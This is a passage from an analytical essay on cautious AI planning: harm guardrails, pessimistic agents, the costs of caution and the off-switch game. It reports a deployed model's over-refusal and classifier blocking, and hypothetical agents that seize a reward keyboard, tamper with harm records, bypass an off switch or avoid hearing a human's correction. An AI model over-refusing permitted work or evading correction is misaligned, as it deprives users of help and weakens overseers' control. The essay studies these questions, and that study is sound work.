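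The guarantee, Proposition 4.5 of the paper, relies on the same fact about the posterior of a true model. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the maximum in the set, for any action at any time. Suppose the four theories started out equally likely. An α of 0.1 then requires a δ above 0.4, so the guaranteed probability is below 60 percent. Raising it to 95 percent requires an α below 0.0125. The set then includes theory D, so the guardrail blocks the action. It would also block almost anything that is dangerous under even one surviving theory.

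Bengio and colleagues also prove two simpler bounds, which do worse here. One multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. For 95 percent assurance, this gives 0.045 / (0.05 × 0.25) = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The other uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product, which is theory D's 0.9. It requires the observations to be independent draws from a fixed source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees. Even then, it holds only after enough observations, and the proof doesn't specify how many.

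### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden rule determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, plus some noise. If a single reward exceeds a limit close to the average reward of a typical best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

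The agent starts by giving all 1,024 possible rules the same probability and updates after each pull. It picks arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds:

- One cheated by using the true probability of an explosion. It nearly eliminated explosions when the threshold was low enough, but at a threshold of 0.1 they were common. That isn't surprising, since 25 pulls with a 10 percent risk each lead to an explosion 93 percent of the time. To keep the risk for a whole episode below 10 percent, each pull would need a risk below about 0.4 percent.
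- The guardrail that used the posterior average had no explosions at low thresholds and many at higher ones. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- With α close to 1, the guardrail that used the set rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk brought extra reward up to a point, until early explosions cut too many episodes short. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
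- The guardrail based on the bound for independent observations was about as cautious as the set with a low α.

At moderate values of α, the set did about as well as the average. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the set. The test also favored averaging, because the program picked the hidden rule with equal probabilities, as the agent's prior assumed. A test with a misleading prior would be more informative.

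The team also measured how often the set's maximum was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally likely rules, the theorem guarantees this 95 percent of the time only if α is below about 0.00005. At larger values, the maximum was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall rate came from the safer arms, where an underestimate matters less.

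### If the true model is missing

Both designs assume that the true model has positive prior probability. If it doesn't, the set can shrink to a single wrong model. This would happen with the deployment script, where the agent became nearly certain that the failure rate was 1 percent when it was actually 5 percent. If a failed run counts as harm, a guardrail with α at 0.001 and a threshold of 2 percent would then let every run go ahead. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.9999 would also keep only the wrong model.

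Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. Suppose these put the chance of heads at 60 and 40 percent, and tails is the harmful outcome. While both theories are in the set, the highest estimate for tails is 60 percent, above the true 50. But with α at 0.1, the agent drops the tails-biased theory once heads leads by six, and the estimate falls to 40 percent. After 100 flips, heads leads by at least six about three times in ten.

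Cohen and Hutter make the assumption easier to accept by including every world model that a computer could run within given limits on time and memory. But this gives each model a smaller prior probability, which weakens the bounds, and makes the calculation infeasible. Their algorithm goes through every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, an allowed error of 0.01, three actions and three possible results per action, it would have to go through about 10⁴² futures.

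The algorithm also finds the worst model separately at every step, although the agent's definition requires one model to hold throughout. As with the two jammed doors, this can make the algorithm more cautious than the agent it approximates.

The guardrail has similar difficulties. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and that a complete theory of the world will usually be too large to work with. They suggest training neural networks to make the estimates, but then the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate. They also have not yet established a limit on how much harmless activity the guardrail would block, and propose a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's as a possible solution. Some overblocking may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that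 can produce any text, if no algorithm can always tell forbidden outputs from permitted ones, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

### Whether precedent is safe

Another weakness of the pessimistic agent is that its theorem protects only against events that haven't happened yet. If the mentor once deleted a folder under legal hold and nobody noticed, the theorem doesn't protect against the agent deleting another. The theorem also doesn't cover anything the mentor does. And it covers only events that a program can recognize from the agent's record of its actions, observations and rewards. If nothing in the record distinguishes a folder under legal hold from an unused one, the agent can't treat deleting the folder under hold as new.

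Tampering with the record is a harder case, and here a set has an advantage over an average. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether harm counts when it occurs or when the system records it. As long as the recording system works, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so more data won't help identify the right one. But if α is small enough, both probably stay in the set. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt.

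Cohen and Hutter describe the same ambiguity about reward. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's reward. One model equates reward with the number they type, and another with how satisfied they are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives that plan no more value than the second model does, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter call this an informal argument that doesn't settle the matter. (It also concerns only interference with the reward, and an agent that leaves the keyboard alone might still resist shutdown.)

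### LawZero's later guardrail

LawZero, a nonprofit research organization that Bengio founded in Montréal, has also worked on a guardrail that uses one posterior instead of a set. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Training moves the Predictor toward a single Bayesian posterior and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how the answers are used.

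That code compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, *p*₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, *p*₀. It withholds the answer if

ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α.

Here α limits the rise in the log-odds of harm and is unrelated to how plausible a theory is. In the example with four theories, *p*₁ is the average, 0.086. If the risk without the answer is 0.01, the log-odds rise by 2.2, but if it is already 0.08, they rise by less than 0.1. A disaster that will happen anyway, like the server-room fire, therefore doesn't block every answer, as it would if the code checked only *p*₁. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe. It also treats a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 percent about the same as a rise from 1 to 9 percent, which may be too strict for small harms.

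This guardrail lacks the main protection of the earlier one, because a plausible theory that predicts harm can no longer block an action alone and can only raise the average estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on the posterior to represent uncertainty, on a cautious choice of α, and on abstaining when the estimates are poor.

Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that hides risks. It says that

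probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, they group the possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the Predictor has to miss the danger on all 10,000 turns. If each miss had a 1 percent probability and the misses were independent, the probability of missing every one would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

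That figure is a poor guide because it assumes independence, which the theorem doesn't. A Predictor that wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make most of those mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice, and that deliberate searches for dangerous Predictors could prove that *R* is large but not that it is small. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data. Safety here means safety according to the posterior, which may not account for the relevant hazards.

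Small risks can also add up. If each of thirty answers raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, a risk of 1 percent would become about 17 percent, even though every answer stayed within the limit of 0.2 per answer. The paper therefore requires a separate check on the total risk, but leaves most of the design of a risk budget to later work.

All of this depends on good probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models, none trained as LawZero proposes, give probabilities that are at least consistent. Suppose a model puts the chance of a legal hold at 10 percent, and the chance of a complaint at 90 percent with a hold and 1 percent without one. The overall chance of a complaint should then be 9.9 percent, so the model would be inconsistent if it answered 5 percent when asked for that chance directly.

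GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps below two percentage points. Three other models had inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a guardrail that doesn't know the right answer could still abstain when the gap is large. But answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Measured in log-odds, the average errors of the two most consistent models were three to four times as large as their gaps. Potash kept the true probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, whereas a guardrail will often have to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

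## Measuring what caution costs

A guardrail that blocked every action would prevent every accident, and nobody would use it. To judge a cautious agent, a designer has to measure what the caution costs as well as what it prevents. Suppose the storage agent fears a legal hold and asks a person instead of deleting. The designer needs to know:

- how much reward the agent loses when the feared scenario is false. If the files are unused, asking costs 70 points compared with deleting.
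- how much harm it avoids when the scenario is true. Under a legal hold, asking saves 430.
- what share of its actions it refuses or refers to a person.

The share is the easiest to measure, because the agent's logs contain it, but it doesn't show whether the caution was worthwhile. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 folders, of which ten are under legal hold and the rest are unused. It asks about 80 of them, including nine of the ten under hold, and deletes the others. The 71 needless questions lose 4,970 points and the nine useful ones save 3,870, so the agent ends up 1,100 points worse off than if it had deleted everything.

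### The break-even probability

Let *c* be the reward a cautious plan loses when the feared scenario is false, *b* the harm it avoids when the scenario is true, and *p* the probability of the scenario. The cautious plan does better on average when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Asking instead of deleting breaks even when the probability that a folder is under legal hold is 70/500, or 14 percent. In the example, only 9 of the 80 folders the agent asked about (11 percent) were under legal hold, so asking lost points overall.

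The answer also depends on which bolder plan the designer uses for comparison. Archiving instead of deleting loses 20 points if the files are unused and saves 380 under a legal hold, so it breaks even when the chance of a hold is 5 percent. Asking instead of archiving loses 50 points in the first case and saves 50 in the second, so it breaks even at 50 percent. If these are the only two scenarios, a worst-case planner that asks is too cautious unless a legal hold is more likely than not, because archiving already avoids most of the harm.

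An averaging planner that knew *p* would switch plans at the break-even point by itself. A worst-case planner therefore beats it only if *p* is above that point and the averaging planner believes it is below. When that happens, the average gain from caution is

(*p* − break-even probability) × (*b* + *c*).

If *p* is below the break-even point, the same formula gives a negative number, which is the average cost of the caution.

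Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, applied this reasoning to whether the Port of Los Angeles should harden a container terminal against extreme flooding at its next upgrade. The edge of the terminals is about 3.7 meters above mean sea level, and high-voltage lines run underneath at 2.8 meters. The team used robust decision making, but assigned probabilities to the factors scientists understand well and varied only the deeply uncertain ones. This gave the port a break-even probability to compare with whatever weak evidence it had about extreme sea levels.

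The usual alternative is to choose a "worst case" and build for it. Sriver and colleagues point out that a worst case that is too mild can lead to overconfidence, while one that is too severe can waste money. Published estimates of the highest possible sea level in 2100 vary so much that the choice of estimate could largely determine the cost. For comparison, the team ran a full probabilistic analysis, which led to similar recommendations.

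### A slot machine that may hide a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. They built an infra-Bayesian agent, which averages where it has probabilities and plans for the worst case where it doesn't. As a check, they first gave it a single hypothesis with ordinary probabilities, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simple tests.

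In the main test, a slot machine has two arms. One gives 1 point 70 percent of the time and the other gives 1 point 30 percent of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm is better. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points on each pull. The reported results imply that this chance was 1 percent and that each run lasted 100 pulls.

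In a risky world, the higher-reward arm is therefore worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points per pull, against 0.3 for the other arm, so avoiding it gains 9.6 points. In a safe world, avoiding it loses 0.4 points. Avoiding it breaks even when the probability of a risky world is 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 percent.

The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but none for whether the world was risky. It judged each arm by the lower of two values, the arm's value in a risky world and its value in a safe one. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The greedy Bayesian agent always pulled the arm with the higher expected value.

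| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is an expected value summed over a whole run. Even the cautious agents had some catastrophes, because they had to find out which arm gave the higher reward before they could avoid it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have pulled the trapped arm until it lost 1,000 points. A 1 percent risk taken 100 times causes at least one loss in 63 percent of runs, which is close to the 65 percent in the table.

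Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a world at random from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one. This hardly helped. With the wrong prior, the catastrophe rate was still 64.5 percent. With the right prior, it was 7.5 percent, higher than for the greedy agent, because the agent occasionally drew a safe world and acted on it.

The result shows that worst-case planning can protect an agent from a bad prior, but the Bayesian agent's prior was extremely bad. The agent put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent when the true figure was 99 percent. It would have behaved cautiously with any prior above about 4 percent. If it had allowed a 5 percent chance that its figure should have been 99 percent, its overall prior would have been 5.9 percent, and it would have preferred the safer arm from the start. With the correct prior, it did exactly as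 well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

In the mostly safe worlds, the median slightly understates the Bayesian agent's regret because it ignores the one world in a hundred that was risky. An agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm until it loses has an expected regret of about 600 in a risky world. Including those worlds raises the Bayesian agent's average regret to roughly 7, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent, so caution still increased regret on average. A designer should report the average and the worst few percent of runs along with the median, since the harm that caution is meant to prevent may not show up in the median.

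In a safe world, caution would lose the infra-Bayesian agent even more points over a longer run. It loses 0.4 points on nearly every pull, so after 1,000 pulls it would have lost about 400. Pulling the worse arm never reveals whether the better one hides a trap, and the agent could find out only by risking the loss it is trying to avoid. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a starker example, in which one first move leads to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell, and the agent can't tell which is which. No policy has low regret in both versions. The paper concludes that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

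The slot machine also has no states, so a pull doesn't change what the agent can do next, whereas deleting a folder does. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems to later work, so their experiment can't show how the loss from caution grows over a long plan.

### An agent that never learns from its rewards

In another test by Aryal and colleagues, arm 1 gives 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent is given only these ranges, and an unknown, possibly hostile process picks new probabilities within them before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower ends of the ranges and always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 points per pull.

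The infra-Bayesian agent pulls arm 2, so its largest possible regret is 0.3 per pull, which occurs if arm 1 has a reward rate of 0.7 and arm 2 has 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent did better than the Bayesian ones in this worst-case sense, but the comparison gave it an advantage, because each Bayesian agent was certain of one corner of the allowed range, and some corners favor arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole range would also choose arm 2.

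Always pulling arm 2 doesn't minimize the largest expected regret either. An agent that pulls arm 1 at random with probability 3/8 reduces it to about 0.19, provided the process has no advance information about each random choice.

The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 had given a higher reward a thousand times in a row. Aryal and colleagues defend this because a hostile process could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. That caution is sensible against such an opponent. But if the probabilities were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would earn about 300 fewer points over 1,000 pulls than by pulling arm 1, and nothing it saw would make it switch. A designer who uses a set like this should have good reason to think that past rewards don't help predict future ones.

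### Learning from old records

Much more evidence about caution comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out during training. A company could train a storage agent this way on its administrators' past decisions.

The main danger is overestimating actions that the records barely cover. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 50 points, and the agent's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 20. The action that looks best will seem to be worth about 81 points on average, because the agent picks the one with the largest overestimate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

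*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that an agent that ignores this problem may need records that are informative about every possible policy to be sure of finding a good one. The paper's remedy, the pessimism principle, is to plan for the worst case among the worlds consistent with the records. Most later methods follow some version of it, often by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward of unfamiliar actions.

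Pessimism isn't always the best choice, however. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the simplest case, in which an agent has *n* recorded pulls of each arm of a slot machine and must choose one arm. They scored each arm by

average recorded reward + α/√*n*,

where a negative α makes the agent pessimistic about arms with few records and a positive α makes it optimistic. Suppose one arm has an average of 0.6 from 100 pulls and another has 0.7 from four pulls. With α at −1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the agent picks the first arm. With α at 0 or 1, it picks the second.

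Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic agents all have nearly the best possible worst-case regret, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. They also prove that a method that is optimal in one environment must do far worse than the best method in some other environment. Pessimism works well if the records cover at least one good arm thoroughly, while optimism works well if they cover all the bad arms thoroughly, because the agent can then avoid them.

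The first condition is much easier to meet. If three arms out of ten, picked at random, have plenty of records, the pessimistic agent has a better regret bound than the optimistic one at least 119 times in 120. With only two arms, one of them well covered, the guarantee falls to one time in two. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is optimal if regret counts for less in problems where the value of the best arm is hard to estimate. So wanting a good worst case isn't enough to justify pessimism, which depends on what the records are likely to contain or on how a designer weighs different problems.

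### Averaging without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an offline agent can do by averaging results over many world models. Its system, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), trains 100 world models on the same records and treats them as an approximate posterior. It then looks for the policy with the best average result across the models. The policy can use its memory of past events to infer which model fits.

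Another two-armed slot machine illustrates the idea. The records cover only the first arm, which pays 1 point half the time, and the world models disagree only about the second arm. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always pulls the first arm, however good the second one is. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better.

Suppose that, in a run of 100 pulls, the agent tries the second arm ten times before deciding. If that arm yields a point 20 percent of the time, the agent loses 3 points on the trial. If it yields a point 80 percent of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent gains 30 points over the run. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the second arm has more than about a 9 percent chance (3/33) of being the better one. Caution is a poor choice here because a mistake loses few points and the agent can correct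 it. In the trap experiment, by contrast, one unlucky pull lost 1,000 points.

Larger tasks bring back the problem of overestimation. NEUBAY reduces it with long rollouts, which are imagined sequences of actions inside a world model. The estimated value of an action is

rewards over *H* imagined steps + γ^*H* × estimated value of everything afterward.

The last estimate is the most likely to be too high. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, as in most of these tests, its weight is 90 percent after 10 steps but only 8 percent after 256. Long rollouts therefore rely less on it and more on the rewards the model predicts.

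But small errors in a world model also build up over a long rollout. NEUBAY stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, and it normalizes values inside each model to keep the predictions from growing out of control. Most rollouts could then run for dozens or hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues made the stopping rule so strict that rollouts lasted only about one to ten steps, the average score on one group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. (The stopping rule is itself a form of caution, and the system also uses the lower of two value estimates during training, so it hasn't removed every safeguard against optimism.)

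The tests used 33 datasets from two standard collections, D4RL and NeoRL, all involving simulated robots. In the locomotion tasks, a robot runs, hops or walks; in Adroit, a robotic hand handles objects; and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. A score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert policy, though some agents score above 100.

| Tasks | Sets of records | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a world model |
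|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

Conservative methods therefore had the best average in every group, by a large margin in AntMaze. NEUBAY had the best result so far on seven of the 33 sets, but only three of those improvements were statistically significant. Its relative performance depended on the records. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 sets that came from poor policies, 5 of the 7 that came from better policies and covered a moderate range of behavior, and 3 of the 15 that covered only a narrow range.

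A fairer test of caution changes only how cautious the system is. Ni and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY and increasing it in steps. On D4RL locomotion, the average score stayed at about 80 with small penalties, then fell to 73.1 and 57.4 with large ones. On NeoRL locomotion, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 64.7 to 61.5. In AntMaze, the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0, excluding two mazes that NEUBAY almost never solved. So this kind of penalty alone can't explain the conservative methods' lead in AntMaze.

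However, these averages combine tasks with very different results. On one hopping-robot dataset, a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the best rival's 110.8. This gives designers a reason to try several penalty strengths on the actual task before deciding that caution lowers performance too much.

The ability to adapt, which made averaging attractive in the slot-machine example, also mattered less than expected in some tasks. Without its memory, the agent scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and slightly higher than before on NeoRL, but its AntMaze score fell almost to zero. Memory helped when the agent had something important to discover, such as the layout of the maze.

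These benchmarks measure the reward lost to caution much better than the harm it avoids, because a simulated robot that falls over loses points and can start again. Ni and colleagues recommend putting penalties back in when safety is critical. They also tuned each agent's settings by its score in the true environment, which is common in this research but impossible for a designer who can't safely test the agent there. A cautious method might do better in the comparison if designers had to choose the settings from the records alone.

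### Excess caution in a deployed agent

Caution can be hard to measure after a model is released. The AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 had very low rates of over-refusal, meaning refusal to answer harmless requests, in tests of Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the released product also had classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous uses, and outside testers found it far more cautious on the subjects these programs cover.

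According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Refusing nearly every question in a subject is a sign of excess caution, because a system that could tell harmless questions from dangerous ones would answer many of them.

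How far the score drops depends on how the tester counts tasks that the older model takes over. Suppose it takes over 8 percent of tasks, and answers 55 percent of those correctly where the new model would have answered 70 percent. The overall score falls by 1.2 percentage points if the tester counts the older model's answers, and by 5.6 if the tester counts each takeover as a failure. Vals AI published scores of both kinds. The lower score is more relevant to someone who needs the new model's abilities, and the higher one to someone who only needs a usable answer.

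When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. It also said the classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than those of another model, Opus 5. Fewer false alarms are an improvement only if the classifiers still catch the dangerous requests. To check this, a designer should test them on a set of dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones, and report the results for each.

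A company can test its storage agent in the same way with pairs of folders that differ only in the danger, because one appears on a complete and current list of lawsuits and the other doesn't. An agent that asks about both equally often is being cautious without using the evidence. If it asks even when every scenario in its set favors archiving, the cause may be the planning method, since a rectangular set can combine scenarios into a danger that nobody proposed. The company should also repeat the test after the agent has handled a few hundred folders. If the agent still refers as large a share of folders to a person, although the answers were nearly always "delete it", it probably isn't learning from them.

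## Testing whether the agent accepts correction

A company might accept an agent that seldom asks before acting, as long as it stops when an administrator tells it to. Planning against a set of scenarios can make an agent more or less likely to stop, depending on what differs between the scenarios.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without being sure what that is. The robot moves first and has three options:

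- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. This is worth *U* to the person, and the robot doesn't know *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the person knows *U* and chooses rationally, deferring yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Neither of the other options can do better, whatever *U* is. An averaging planner therefore never loses by deferring, and it gains if it gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

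Suppose an administrator knows the status of the storage agent's folder and can halt the deletion. Deleting at once is worth 83 on average. If the agent defers, the administrator allows the deletion when the files are unused and halts it otherwise, which is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. (Deferring costs nobody any time in this game, unlike asking a person in the earlier table.)

The argument requires the person's decision to depend on *U*. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. The robot must also have some doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and has good reason not to offer the toddler an off switch.

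They also work out the case of a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

where *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More doubt makes deferring more attractive. But a designer can't simply program in extra doubt, because the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

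### A person who sometimes gives the wrong answer

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small chance of human error can stop an AI from deferring. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice and believes that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if she always answers correctly, and 40.5 − 41ε if she answers wrongly with probability ε. The assistant therefore books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

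The storage agent tolerates more administrator error because a wrong deletion loses more points. If the administrator errs at rate *e*, deferring is worth 95 − 107*e*, which falls below 83 only when *e* exceeds about 11 percent.

Neth also points out that deferring and learning are different. At an error rate of 2 percent, the assistant is willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. A company that only checks whether its agent asks questions would not find out whether the answers affect what the agent does.

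The game was originally appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify the right reward function. If people can err, designers need the right prior instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

### When evidence makes the agent less sure

Neth also argues that some agents would rather not hear the answer. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility, and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that this result doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those represented by a credal set.

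One reason is dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) defines this as a case in which the range of probabilities for an event becomes strictly wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. The standard example is a coin flipped twice. Each flip is fair, but the agent knows nothing about how the flips are related, so the second might always match the first or always differ from it. Before the first flip, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly one half. After the agent sees the first flip, however it lands, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

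The same thing can happen when an agent consults an administrator it doesn't know. Suppose an action gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 10, so it is worth 2 on average. Before acting, the agent can ask the administrator whether the action is good. For all the agent knows, the administrator might always be right, always be wrong, or fall anywhere in between, so after either a yes or a no, the probability that the action is good ranges from 0 to 1. A worst-case planner then values the action at −10 and stops, which earns nothing. It can foresee this, so it prefers not to hear the answer and would even give up points to avoid it, which also gives other people a way to profit from the agent.

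Dilation occurs here only because the administrator might be wrong more than half the time. If the error rate is between 5 and 50 percent, a yes never lowers the probability that the action is good, and a no never raises it. The planner still prefers not to listen. If it listened, it would act after a yes and stop after a no, and if the error rate were 50 percent, that would earn 1 point on average instead of the 2 it would get by not listening.

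An agent that could commit to a plan in advance would have no reason to avoid the answer, but it would be no more obedient, because it could plan to listen and then act anyway. Bradley and Steele favor decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require it to, but under a theory that permits avoidance, a designer still has no guarantee that the agent will take the evidence.

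In response to a similar criticism, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an agent can learn by ordinary Bayesian updating and still represent imprecision in what people want. They think it should represent this imprecision because people can't always compare two options. Someone who has to choose anyway may answer differently on different days. These changes look like error to the agent, which then stops deferring if it is certain of its estimates.

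### What the scenarios disagree about

None of these problems arises in the off-switch game if the person never errs. Deferring is then at least as good as acting or stopping in every scenario, so its worst case is at least as good too, and a worst-case planner has no reason to bypass the switch. (It may be indifferent, though. The lowest payoff for deferring over the folder is 0, the same as for stopping, so the designer needs a tie-break.)

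With a fallible person, the two kinds of planner can disagree in either direction. Suppose an action gains 10 points with probability *p* and otherwise loses 10, and the person errs at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), stopping is worth 0, and deferring is worth

10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

In the first case, the agent knows that *p* is 0.8 but doesn't know how reliable the person is.

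| Scenario | Act | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Person errs 5% of the time | 6 | 7.5 |
| Person errs 30% of the time | 6 | 5 |
| Average, with equal weights | 6 | 6.25 |
| Lowest | 6 | 5 |

The averaging planner defers and the worst-case planner acts. In the second case, the agent knows that the person is wrong 15 percent of the time but isn't sure of its own judgment.

| Scenario | Act | Defer |
|---|---|---|
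| *p* = 0.4 (weight 0.04) | −2 | 2.5 |
| *p* = 0.9 (weight 0.96) | 8 | 7.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Lowest | −2 | 2.5 |

Now the averaging planner acts and the worst-case planner defers. Worst-case planning exaggerates whatever doubt the scenarios contain, so the agent trusts either the person or its own plan less, depending on which one the doubt is about.

If the agent doesn't randomize, minimax regret leads it to defer in both cases. Minimax regret doesn't always favor deferring, though. If the higher error rate in the first case were 40 percent instead of 30, both minimax regret and averaging would lead the agent to act.

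When the agent has exact values for *p*, the probability that it is right, and *e*, the probability that the person is wrong, deferring beats acting if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. A worst-case planner that allows every combination of the two compares the highest values of *e* and 1 − *p* in its set. If *p* could be 0.4 or 0.9 and *e* could be 0.05 or 0.3, the planner defers, because the person's highest chance of being wrong is 30 percent and its own is 60 percent. A designer who includes scenarios about unreliable administrators should therefore also include scenarios about an unreliable agent.

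These cases assume equal gains and losses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers any beliefs and any kind of human error, and shows that the averaging robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

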